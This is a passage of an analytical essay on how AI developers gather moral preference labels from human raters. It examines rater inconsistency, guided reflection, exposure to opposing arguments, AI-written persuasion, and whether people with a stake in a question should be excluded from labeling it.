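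Most of this has little to do with moral judgment. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers didn't attribute any of those four to a lack of opinion. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The rate among very similar pairs is 19.9% in the main results but 54.9% in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold and far more pairs.

No one rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so the researchers compared prompts that made similar requests in different words. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably see some difference between ignoring an alarm and disabling a shutdown system, but it is hard to see how that could justify a difference of 100 points.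 Across three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The best-known results come from a third measure, the inconsistency ratio. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

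Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme more alike than randomly picked prompts. Raters with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than other raters, and the correlation between the ratio and a rater's average harm score was −.65.

The inconsistency ratio compares a rater's scores for different prompts, so it doesn't test whether she would repeat her own judgments. A low ratio doesn't by itself show that she judges better or notices harms that careless raters miss. In one pair of prompts about self-injury, the first asks which household items people misuse, in order to avoid the risks, and the second asks a similar question without giving that reason. Ghafouri and colleagues think the second should get a higher harm rating, and they count a rater as consistent on this pair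 if she scores it more than 15 points higher. But that gap also increases the variance of her scores within the theme, which tends to raise her inconsistency ratio. A rater who gives every prompt about self-injury a score of 95 would look more consistent by that ratio.

Another difficulty is that raters who give scores near 100 have less room to vary their scores. Suppose two raters see the same differences in harm between eight prompts, but the strict rater considers each prompt 40 points more harmful. She would give the worst two 110 and 120, but the scale stops at 100.

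| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for four mild prompts | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Scores for four severe prompts on one theme | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 90, 100, 100, 100 |
| Variance on the severe theme | 125 | 19 |
| Variance across all eight prompts | 750 | 523 |
| Approximate inconsistency ratio | 0.17 | 0.04 |

On the severe theme, the strict rater looks more than four times as steady, although she is no better at telling the prompts apart. Comparing each rater with their own random baseline corrects for people who use a narrow range of scores throughout, but doesn't remove this effect. The effect reverses for the mild prompts, where the strict rater has the higher ratio (0.24 against 0.17). The overall result would therefore depend on how many prompts are near the top of the scale.

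Ghafouri and colleagues' appendices report no check for this ceiling effect, so it could explain some, all or none of the correlation. One check would be to repeat the analysis using only themes with scores mostly near the middle of the scale. A better one would be to have people rate the same prompts twice and see whether those who give the same ratings both times are still stricter.

The finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't give the total number of prompts behind the percentage. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of steadier raters gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of less steady raters did so on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the combined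 28 out of about 151. In the second case, keeping only the steadier raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

Whichever figure is right, a developer couldn't identify the steadier raters from a questionnaire. Age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained little or none of the difference in ratios. The ratios also varied more between themes than between raters. This suggests that a person who seems steady on privacy may not be steady on self-harm, though part of the variation between themes may arise because some contain more varied prompts.

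The alternative is to test stability directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items before each repeat. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters by stability. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score between 70% and 90% on 20 repeats. Even a perfect score would show only that her answers are consistent, not that they are correct.

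### Does a reflective conversation help?

Another approach is to guide people's reflection before they label anything. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* with nine people, using cases from the Moral Machine in which a driverless car must stay on course or swerve, and either choice may harm someone.

Each participant explained their choices in a few cases to a language model. The model guessed which features of the cases mattered to them, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their response. The conversation took about 18 minutes on average. The participant then labeled 50 cases. A language model given the whole conversation correctly predicted 65% of the participant's labels on cases it hadn't seen. A version given people's explanations but no reflective conversation was right 53% of the time, barely better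 than guessing.

Accuracy here means agreement with the participant's own labels. If someone always chose to save rich people over poor ones, a model that learned this rule would score 100%. So the result is about how well people communicated their views, not whether those views were correct.

The study also doesn't show that the conversation changed anyone's labels, because participants labeled the cases after it and the researchers scored both versions of the model against those labels. Only one of the nine participants revised their thinking enough to go back and repeat the first stage. In a companion study, 21 people judged whether a character in an apple-picking game behaved respectfully, and seven of them went back. Some participants said in interviews that the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant, so guided reflection may do more when the concept is vague.

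The improvement on the Moral Machine cases is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels did better than the conversational method, predicting the rest of the labels with 79% accuracy. The conversational method used only six examples and GPT-3.5, an early model, so a newer model might come closer to that accuracy.

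To test whether reflection improves labels, researchers would have to assign some raters to the conversation and others to an unrelated task of the same length, then compare their labels. They could include pairs for which part of the right answer is known, such as the deposit dispute with the names changed. If the raters who had reflected were less swayed by the names, that would be evidence of better judgment, unlike a language model's success at predicting their labels.

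## Does hearing opposing arguments improve moral labels?

Reflection seems to work better when people have something new to think about, and the best case for the other side could provide that. A rater who sides with the tenant in the deposit dispute could read the landlord's strongest arguments before giving her final label. Whether this improves the label depends on how she responds to those arguments.

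### From exposure to revision

When developers say that a rater has heard the other side, they could mean that the rater saw the opposing argument, understood it, could state it fairly, or considered that it might be right. A rater can do each of these without doing the next.

| Stage | How a developer could measure it | How a rater could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: she sees the argument | Log whether she opens the page and for how long | Leave the page open and do something else |
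| Comprehension: she understands it | Ask questions about its content | Paste the text and the questions into a chatbot |
| Fair restatement: she can put it as its supporters would | Have supporters grade her version without knowing who wrote it | Have a chatbot write it |
| Willingness to revise: she would change her label for a good reason | Compare her labels before and after | Start with an answer she doesn't believe, then "change" to the one she does |

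Most experiments measure only whether participants saw and understood the opposing arguments. ConsiderIt, an online system for political discussion, encourages people to restate positions they don't hold, but a good restatement doesn't prove an open mind, since competitive debaters can argue either side. Paying raters for revisions would be worse, because they would soon learn to supply them.

### Do people moderate their views or dig in?

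The best-known experiment on exposure to opposing views suggests that it can make people more polarized. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group from each party $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side, but participants didn't know it would do so when they accepted.

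Many participants missed some of the messages they had agreed to read, even with money at stake. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages and identifying an animal whose picture the account had posted and then deleted. About 62% of those who followed the accounts answered all the questions about content, and 50% identified the animal.

Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans on a seven-point scale of policy views. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues also give a figure of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the messages. They calculated it by assuming that the offer affected no one else, which attributes the whole difference between the groups to those 53 people. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that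 attentive readers reacted five times as strongly.

It is also unclear what the Republicans were reacting to. Bail and colleagues couldn't rule out that the Republicans simply saw more politics than usual or disliked hearing from elites. Posts by politicians are also far from the best case for the other side.

Later experiments have mostly found no backlash. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) asked 639 people to read an article every other day for 12 days, paste in its address and write a short reaction. Liberals were assigned very conservative sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives very left-wing ones such as Democracy Now. Their views on five political issues became no more extreme than those of a control group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) found no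 backlash in three survey experiments. People's views moved towards the information they received.

Longer exposure may even moderate people's views. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited about 800 regular Fox News viewers, assigned more than 300 of them to watch CNN instead, paid them $15 an hour, and regularly quizzed them on the content, according to CJR (2022), a journalism magazine. These viewers watched an average of nearly six hours of CNN a week. The resulting paper is titled *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

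Smaller changes in what people see may not change their views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election that cut 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs.

Tone probably matters too. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much partisan hostility and antidemocratic content 1,256 people saw on X for ten days (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). People who saw more felt colder towards the other party, and people who saw less felt warmer. A developer who wants raters to consider the landlord's case should therefore remove any insults from his arguments before showing them.

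Backlash doesn't seem to be a serious risk for a developer who does this. But these experiments measured only whether political views changed, so they don't show whether the views improved. An ordinary preference label would also miss much of the change, since a rater who becomes more strongly opposed to the landlord still gives the same label.

### When raters argue with each other

Researchers can measure whether arguing improves raters' answers if the questions have right answers. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) built Cicero, a system that pairs two crowd workers who answered a question differently. The workers discuss the question in a chat window, and each can then change their answer.

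In one task, workers read a sentence and judged whether it showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules are not always obvious. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city. Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while only reading someone else's written justification and reconsidering raised it by 6.8 points. In the other task, a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7% to 98.8%.

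Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to see why workers changed their answers. In the sentence task, 79% of changes came from being convinced by an argument and 18% from learning the rules. In the word puzzle, 55% came from an argument, 17% from learning the rules and 28% from agreeing on what a word or concept meant. Agreeing on meanings could be useful for moral labels, since two raters may disagree about whether a reply is "harmful" only because they use the word differently.

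These results are encouraging, but the tasks gave the worker with the right answer an advantage. A worker could settle an argument about the city official by citing the rule, but no rule specifies how much a mother's attachment to her home should count. The word puzzle also paid workers an extra 25 cents for holding the correct answer after a discussion. A developer can't offer that bonus for a moral question, and paying for agreement instead would reward workers for giving in.

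Cicero also provides some evidence about selecting people. Chen and colleagues tried keeping only workers who wrote more complex justifications, as scored by a readability formula, but this shrank the pool considerably and had little effect. They switched to better training followed by a quiz. Among workers who passed, writing complexity did not correlate significantly with initial accuracy. Anthropic's researchers also selected for good writers in 2022, but they looked at dialogues with an AI rather than justifications for a label.

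Each discussion took an average of 225 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for reading a justification and reconsidering. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion for difficult work such as building test sets. A developer could follow that advice by having raters discuss the few hundred moral cases it uses to check an automated judge, rather than every comparison it trains on.

### Showing raters what they hadn't considered

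Raters can also consider opposing views without an opponent to present them. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lays out the choices behind different answers to the same request. Suppose a landlord asks an AI how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The annotator first decides whether the landlord probably wants the lawful procedure, an illegal eviction, or just to complain. The annotator then decides what harm could come from helping him, and whether the AI should refuse, redirect him or find a harmless way to help. Each choice leads to further choices and eventually to different replies. The trees of choices for such requests had 394 possible replies on average.

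Five computer science graduate students tried the system on requests that annotators are known to disagree about. Each spent about ten minutes ranking four replies, then described the ideal reply and what an AI must get right. After exploring the system for about 35 minutes, they revised their descriptions.

Two of the five students changed their ideal reply. The first, whose request asked why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries, initially wanted the AI to begin with the harm such beauty standards do. Afterwards, the student preferred that the AI give the historical and commercial background and ask what the user wanted to explore. The second, whose request asked whether homosexuality is a sin, initially wanted the AI to ask which religious tradition the user meant, and afterwards also accepted a neutral overview. The remaining three kept their ideal reply largely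 the same but added reasons, offers of help or things for the AI to consider.

One of those three had to decide whether an AI should polish an essay that calls European colonization a blessing for indigenous people. The student first favoured refusing, then thought that polishing would be reasonable for a class exercise, then realised that people could use this as an excuse, and went back to refusing. The student's label was the same before and after, so a developer who measures willingness to revise by counting changed labels would miss that the student had reconsidered.

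Three students became more confident and two became less confident. One of the two said that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." Rawls's requirement that a considered judgment feel certain would count against this student, even though the student may have become less certain by understanding the question better.

The study had no comparison group, so 35 more minutes with the original four replies might have had the same effect. The researchers also asked the students whether their ideal reply had changed, which may have encouraged them to find changes. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the trees, so it largely determined which alternatives the students saw. A participant in a parallel test on philosophical questions found the system helpful overall but worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure that I was subjected to".

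### Why did the rater change her mind?

Suppose rater 4 thought the woman should speak to her colleague about his padded expenses before reporting him, but switches sides after discussing the case with rater 1. Rater 1 may have pointed out that a warning would give the colleague time to destroy his receipts. It's also possible that rater 4 didn't want to seem difficult, or that rater 1 was the better talker. The new label is the same in each case, but only the point about the receipts gives a developer much reason to prefer it to the old one.

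A developer can investigate each explanation. To test for social pressure, it could tell some raters how others voted without giving them any arguments. If they switch as often as raters who hear the arguments, the arguments probably have little effect. To reduce the effect of skill, it could have someone rewrite both sides' arguments as plain notes of similar length. If rater 4 says the receipts changed her mind, the developer can ask what she would say if the company already had copies. If she still wants the woman to report him at once, the receipts may not have been her real reason.

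### What if an AI supplies the arguments?

Having an AI write the opposing case for every comparison would be cheap, but it would make the speaker's persuasive skill a bigger problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. People rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points towards the debater's side, and those who talked to an AI moved 4.6 points further than that.

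AI systems also converted more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate, and people largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

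If raters respond to moral arguments in the same way, their labels will tend to favour the side that makes more claims. Asking an AI to argue for both sides may not solve this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that language models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs, so a model that favours tenants could make a weaker case for the landlord. A developer that briefs raters with its own model and then trains the next model on their labels would risk passing the old model's opinions to the new one.

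The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A label collected right after such a conversation may therefore record an opinion the rater won't hold for long, though people can also forget good arguments.

These AI systems were trying to persuade, and a model that tries to inform raters might influence them less. A developer could also give both sides the same number of claims, check the facts before raters see them, and have different models argue each side in turn. If the labels depend on which model argued for the landlord, they partly reflect the models' skill at arguing.

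### Open-minded or just suggestible?

Willingness to revise is an awkward criterion for choosing raters, because the number of times people change their minds doesn't distinguish the open-minded from the suggestible. A developer who keeps the raters who change their minds may end up with people who are too easily persuaded, while keeping those who hold firm may select dogmatists.

A better measure would compare how far a rater moves after strong arguments and after weak ones:

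sensitivity = average movement after strong arguments − average movement after weak arguments

Movement here means points on a 100-point scale towards the argument's conclusion. Three invented raters show how it works:

| Rater | Movement after strong arguments | Movement after weak arguments | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestible | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Dogmatic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Responsive | 18 | 4 | 14 |

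A developer who selected raters only for changing their labels after hearing opposing arguments would choose the suggestible rater, and one who selected for keeping labels unchanged would choose the dogmatic rater. Selecting for sensitivity would favour the responsive rater over both.

It is hard to decide which arguments are strong. If the developer uses the arguments that persuade most people, it will select raters who react like most people. If it relies on its own judgment, it will tend to select raters who share its views. It is safer to start with a reasonable argument and weaken it by adding a flaw that both sides would recognise. For example, a strong argument for the landlord might cite a clause in the tenant's contract that allows him to deduct cleaning costs. The weak version could cite the same clause from another tenant's contract.

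The developer should also test raters with arguments on both sides of each question. In the handgun experiment, numerate people were better at catching a tempting mistake when it went against their politics. If a rater like that saw only arguments she disliked, she would look sensitive even if she accepted any argument for her own side. Her sensitivity should be reasonably high for arguments on both sides.

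Some good raters will still get low scores. A housing lawyer who has heard every argument about deposits has no reason to change her rating when she hears one again, so the cases should contain facts that are new to everyone. A rater who already gives the landlord 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only 5 points, so the developer should use cases on which she starts near the middle.

Ordinary inconsistency also makes the score unreliable unless the test is long. Suppose a rater's answers vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. Sensitivity on one pair of arguments, one strong and one weak, is calculated from four answers, two before and two after, so its standard deviation is 20 points. Averaging over 25 such pairs reduces this to 4 points, which is precise enough to tell the responsive rater from the suggestible one, but not to rank two raters whose true scores differ by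 3 points.

Sensitivity to the quality of an argument may depend as much on working conditions as on the rater. In the experiment on the brother and sister, the quality of the argument mattered mainly to people who had to wait before giving their judgment. A developer who rushes raters through a test could reject people who would have noticed the wrong contract with more time.

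## Should people with a stake in the question be left out?

A landlord and a tenant who are fighting over a deposit shouldn't label their own dispute, because each gains from one of the answers. Other landlords, other tenants, and people who have campaigned for rent control also have a stake, but of different kinds, and it is harder to say whether an AI developer should leave them out too.

| Kind of stake | Example in the deposit dispute | What a developer can observe |
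|---|---|---|
| Material gain | The rater lets out flats | Little, unless the rater declares it |
| Fear of punishment | The rater's own landlord might learn how she voted | Very little, though anonymity can reduce the fear |
| Membership of an affected group | The rater rents her home | Mostly what the rater reports |
| Prior public commitment | The rater has campaigned for rent control | Published statements, if the developer knows her name |
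| Pay and job security | The rater fears losing work if she disagrees with the majority | The terms of work, if the developer sets them |

Developers can learn about most stakes only if raters choose to disclose them, so a rule excluding people with a stake will tend to remove the honest ones. Some people also have good reason not to disclose. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a seriously persecuted group may not be safe if they identify themselves to label data.

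A rater's stake varies from question to question, so a developer could ask about it each time. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of ambiguous posts about social groups, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt to each post. These ratings are easy to collect, but a high one could mean that the rater knows something useful or that she badly wants a particular answer.

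### Why courts remove judges

The best-developed rules on stakes govern recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a case. A US federal judge must withdraw if he has a financial interest in one of the parties, however small. In 1927 the Supreme Court reviewed an Ohio mayor's conviction of a man for possessing alcohol. The mayor earned $12 from the conviction and would have earned nothing from an acquittal. The Court overturned the conviction without asking whether the money had swayed the mayor, because the defendant had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him.

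A developer can apply the same rule without knowing which label is correct, and Rawls's ban on personal gain points the same way.

Research on conflicts of interest supports caution about raters with a stake, even those who are trying to be fair. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. Some played the plaintiff and others the defendant, and all could earn a bonus by accurately predicting what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. The gap was much smaller among people who read the file before learning which side they were on, so much of the bias seems to come from how people read the evidence. A developer can therefore hide which reply benefits whom until raters have read the facts, but this won't help when raters already know their side, as a renter would in a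 dispute between landlords and tenants.

Disclosing a stake is a weaker remedy than it looks. In a study Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005, advisers earned more when other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

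Courts are much less willing to remove judges for belonging to a group. In 1975 a law firm accused of sex discrimination asked Judge Constance Baker Motley, a Black woman and former civil rights lawyer, to withdraw from the case. She refused, saying that if a judge's sex or race were enough to disqualify them, no judge on her court could hear the case. In 2011 another federal judge rejected a claim that Judge Vaughn Walker's long-term relationship with a man should have kept him from ruling on California's ban on same-sex marriage. Courts also make an exception when everyone has a stake. The Supreme Court ruled on federal judges' pay in 1980 because nobody else could. Nearly everyone also has a stake in many of the questions people ask an AI, such as how to treat an ageing parent.

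A court also loses less through recusal than a developer loses by excluding raters with a stake in the question. When a judge withdraws, another takes over, and both parties still argue their case. If a developer excludes everyone who rents, it may have nobody left to explain what losing a deposit does to a tenant.

### What the affected may know

Feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding developed standpoint epistemology, which holds that people's social position affects what they can notice. People with less power often have to understand those with more, while the powerful can get by without understanding them. For example, a tenant soon learns what annoys her landlord, but he may never learn that she skipped meals while waiting for him to return her deposit.

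Most versions of the theory say that poor or oppressed people are well placed to notice certain things if they reflect on their situation, not that they are automatically right. Harding also wanted researchers to examine their own position instead of claiming to have none, an approach she called "strong objectivity". Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to labeling in *Label from Somewhere*. They argue that a rater's position should be visible so that others can scrutinise it. That is an argument for including affected people and asking for their reasons, but not for accepting whatever they say.

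The theory is most convincing about facts that outsiders rarely see, such as how landlords treat tenants who complain. It is less convincing about how to weigh those facts against the landlord's costs. Hardship can also mislead people. A tenant who has only had bad landlords may think that losing a deposit is normal.

Another argument for including affected people doesn't depend on what they know. According to the all-affected principle in political philosophy, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Fleisig and colleagues use both arguments when they claim that members of a group are well suited to judge whether a statement harms it. They say these people are the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. But the people most affected by a decision don't always know the most about it. A baby may be the person most affected and know nothing about the decision,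 while a sociologist who has studied evictions for thirty years may know more about them than most tenants without having a personal stake.

Excluding affected people is most damaging where the sympathetic knowledge that Rawls required comes mainly from personal experience. A developer can sometimes recruit people who used to be affected, such as homeowners who rented for years. That doesn't work for conditions and identities that people usually have for life. Few people are former members of an ethnic group, so excluding current members excludes nearly everyone with direct experience of belonging to it.

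### How members of targeted groups label content

Much of the evidence comes from labels for offensive language. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that combined labels matched the opinions of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, because few of the annotators were Black. When their own model used annotators' backgrounds and survey answers, its average error in predicting a targeted group's mean rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59 points. Such opinions are therefore partly predictable, though this doesn't show whether they are more accurate.

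*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset, directly compares ratings by group members and non-members. 828 people in the United States rated posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. Three members of the group it discussed and three non-members rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). In 27.5% of cases, members and non-members disagreed about whether the post was toxic.

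In the data that Suvarna and colleagues collected, non-members gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Non-members gave clearly lower ratings only to posts about Asians. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), a study of AI models that play the part of annotators, starts instead from the suspicion that members will be stricter, labeling ambiguous posts as hate speech to protect their group.

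Suvarna and colleagues call it "amplified harm" when non-members see harm in a post that members consider benign, and "missed harm" when they fail to see harm that members identify. These names are accurate only if the members are right. That assumption is more reasonable here than it would be for most moral labels, because the researchers asked whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*. Non-members were partly predicting reactions that members are in a better position to report. If the question were whether an AI should refuse to write the post, the members' reactions would be relevant but wouldn't settle it.

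The 27.5% figure probably also overstates the effect of membership, because small panels often disagree by chance. Suppose every rater has a 70% chance of calling a certain post toxic. Two panels of three will then reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time, even if all six raters belong to the same group. To isolate the effect of membership, researchers would need to know how often two panels of members disagree. Ratings by members and non-members did differ by a statistically significant amount overall, though the difference was small for posts about Latinos and Mexicans.

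More information didn't reliably reduce disagreement between the two sides. When Suvarna and colleagues added an invented conversation around each post, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. The researchers treat members' ratings as the correct answers and report that existing moderation tools match them only 63.6% of the time. The tools are therefore poor at predicting what members think, which matters if they are meant to do that.

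*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, cites a 2022 study that instead found people more likely to flag hate speech that targeted their own race. Differences in the posts or in the questions asked could explain the conflict. Suvarna and colleagues used machine-written posts, which may lack the signals that members of the targeted group recognise from real abuse. Because the findings conflict, a developer can't assume that affected people are always stricter or always more lenient.

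Members of an affected group also don't all agree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing members with non-members hides the differences among members. Two gay men can disagree about whether a stranger may use a word that both of them use with friends. A single "gay label" for the stranger's post would hide their disagreement, just as a majority vote of the public hides a minority's view.

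### Are unaffected people neutral?

People outside a group can also have a stake in the ratings, for example if they are anxious not to seem racist. This weakens the usual reason for excluding affected people, which is that everyone else is impartial. If members were overprotective and non-members neutral, non-members should have given lower toxicity ratings than members for every group, but they gave lower ratings for some groups and higher ratings for others. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become especially sensitive about some groups and so overestimate the harm to them.

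Outsiders can also be consistently wrong about other people's lives. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although outside observers tend to assume that such lives are bad. They called this the "disability paradox." Some of those interviewed may have lowered their expectations, so their answers don't settle how good their lives were. But the evidence suggests that a rater who assumes a disabled person must be miserable will often be wrong.

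Professional distance doesn't always prevent such mistakes. Munir and colleagues cite research in which experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts, even though the experts were not affected themselves.

Raters who seem to have no stake may have one that nobody has asked about. A non-disabled rater may become disabled one day, may pay taxes towards other people's care, or may work for an employer who does not want to install a ramp. Judge Motley's point about sex applies here, since people outside one group belong to others.

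### Does lived experience make raters more accurate?

Munir and colleagues think the evidence already favours affected people. They cite Wallace and colleagues as showing that people with "direct lived experience" are significantly more accurate than paid crowdworkers on tasks that need specialist knowledge. They conclude that listening to such people is both fair and necessary for valid data.

The cited study, *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025), compared paid crowdworkers with unpaid visitors who edited a public table of facts about computer science professors. It did not examine who should rate AI values. The unpaid visitors were 1.9 times as accurate on hard-to-find facts and 1.5 times as accurate on facts that required specialist knowledge. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the paid workers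 were right at most about 53% of the time on the hard-to-find facts.

Many of the visitors were presumably students or academics who knew the field firsthand, which could loosely be called lived experience. But Wallace and colleagues compared paid and unpaid people, and the visitors may also have cared more about getting the table right. The result supports asking interested people who know a subject to check facts about it. It provides little evidence about whether a disabled person's moral judgment of advice on disability is more accurate, because there is no list of correct answers to check that judgment against.

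Arzberger and colleagues looked more closely at what experience contributes. They asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlight the passages that mattered, and explain how their own identity had shaped their reactions. The task took 32 minutes on average. The researchers later interviewed five of the workers.

Some workers relied on their own experience, while others imagined themselves in someone else's place. One man said he had never lost a job to a women-only hiring policy but could easily imagine how upset it would make him. A Black woman wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and "tend[ed] to overlook those needs". A developer could respond to an admission like that by sending questions about disability to someone else or briefing her before she answers.

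Experience didn't lead everyone to the same reading. One woman said the beauty advertisement's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it as an insult to her looks. Experience can also make people overconfident about understanding lives that differ from their own. One worker wrote that her past psychological problems gave her a broader understanding of how people with mental disabilities "must see the world". Perhaps they did, but depression may teach someone very little about living with Down's syndrome.

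At least one worker reconsidered after reflecting. She had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent speakers who had learned the language later. This looks like an improvement, because she noticed a relevant fact she had missed. However, the study had no comparison group and didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how often such reflection helps. Some workers also found it painful to revisit their memories, and others wrote almost nothing.

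### One question under three rules

Suppose the parents of a deaf one-year-old ask an AI model whether she should have a cochlear implant, a device that a surgeon fits to give a sense of sound. Reply A recommends the implant and speech therapy, and says the family can think about sign language later. Reply B presents the implant as one option and urges the family to start learning to sign now, whatever they decide. Twelve deaf raters and twelve hearing raters compare the replies, with these invented results:

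| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the affected | 8 | 4 | A |
| Include only the affected | 3 | 9 | B |
| Include both and report separately | 8 hearing, 3 deaf | 4 hearing, 9 deaf | Hearing raters prefer A, deaf raters prefer B |

Excluding deaf raters guards against one real bias, because many deaf people who sign see themselves as members of a language community rather than as disabled, and that community needs new signers. But the rule also removes people who know what it is like to grow up with a cochlear implant that works poorly, or with a family who can't sign. The hearing raters who remain may assume that more hearing is always better.

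**Including only the affected** requires the developer to decide who they are. Deaf adults who sign are affected, and so are deaf adults who rely on implants and speech. Most deaf children have hearing parents, whose lives the decision will also change. The child has the largest stake but can't vote. If the developer recruits through deaf clubs, it will find mostly signers, and the vote of nine to three may reflect little more than where it recruited.

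Reporting the two groups separately keeps information that a combined vote would lose. Pooling all 24 votes gives B a majority of 13 to 11. If the developer added twelve more hearing raters who split as the current ones did, A would win by 19 to 17, even though nobody had learned anything new about implants.

With separate results, the developer can also find out why the groups differ. Deaf raters might explain that implants work better for some children than for others, and that a child who goes without any accessible language in her early years may never fully catch up. The developer can check these claims and share them with the hearing raters. If the hearing vote then moves from 8–4 for A to 5–7, much of the gap was due to knowledge. If it doesn't move, the groups may differ about whether deafness is something to correct, a disagreement that facts alone won't resolve.

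The same approach can test whether either group is neutral. Hearing and deaf raters could each predict what share of adults who received implants as children are glad they did, and the developer could compare the predictions with a survey of such adults. If the hearing raters guess too high and the deaf raters too low, each group is biased towards its own view.

A developer with two sets of labels still has to decide what to train the model on. Here it could write a third reply that explains the implant fully and also recommends signing from the start, then see whether both groups accept it. Other disputes won't have such a compromise, but it is better to discover this after collecting both sets of labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that three later interventions failed to restore a hate speech model's accuracy on contested posts, and argues that developers need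 better representation among the people who label the data.

Under all three rules, the developer should leave out a surgeon whose clinic sells the implants and a teacher who would earn money by giving the family signing lessons. Their experience may be valuable, but they can supply it as evidence for the raters to read. Like the courts, this approach treats direct material gain differently from membership of a group. The developer loses little by excluding them, because it can usually find someone with similar knowledge who isn't selling anything.

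### The stake that every paid rater has

Raters have a stake in their own pay whether or not the question affects them. Munir and colleagues describe workers in poorer countries who suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear they won't be paid. Such a worker may have no stake in deposits or implants and still have a strong reason to give a dishonest label.

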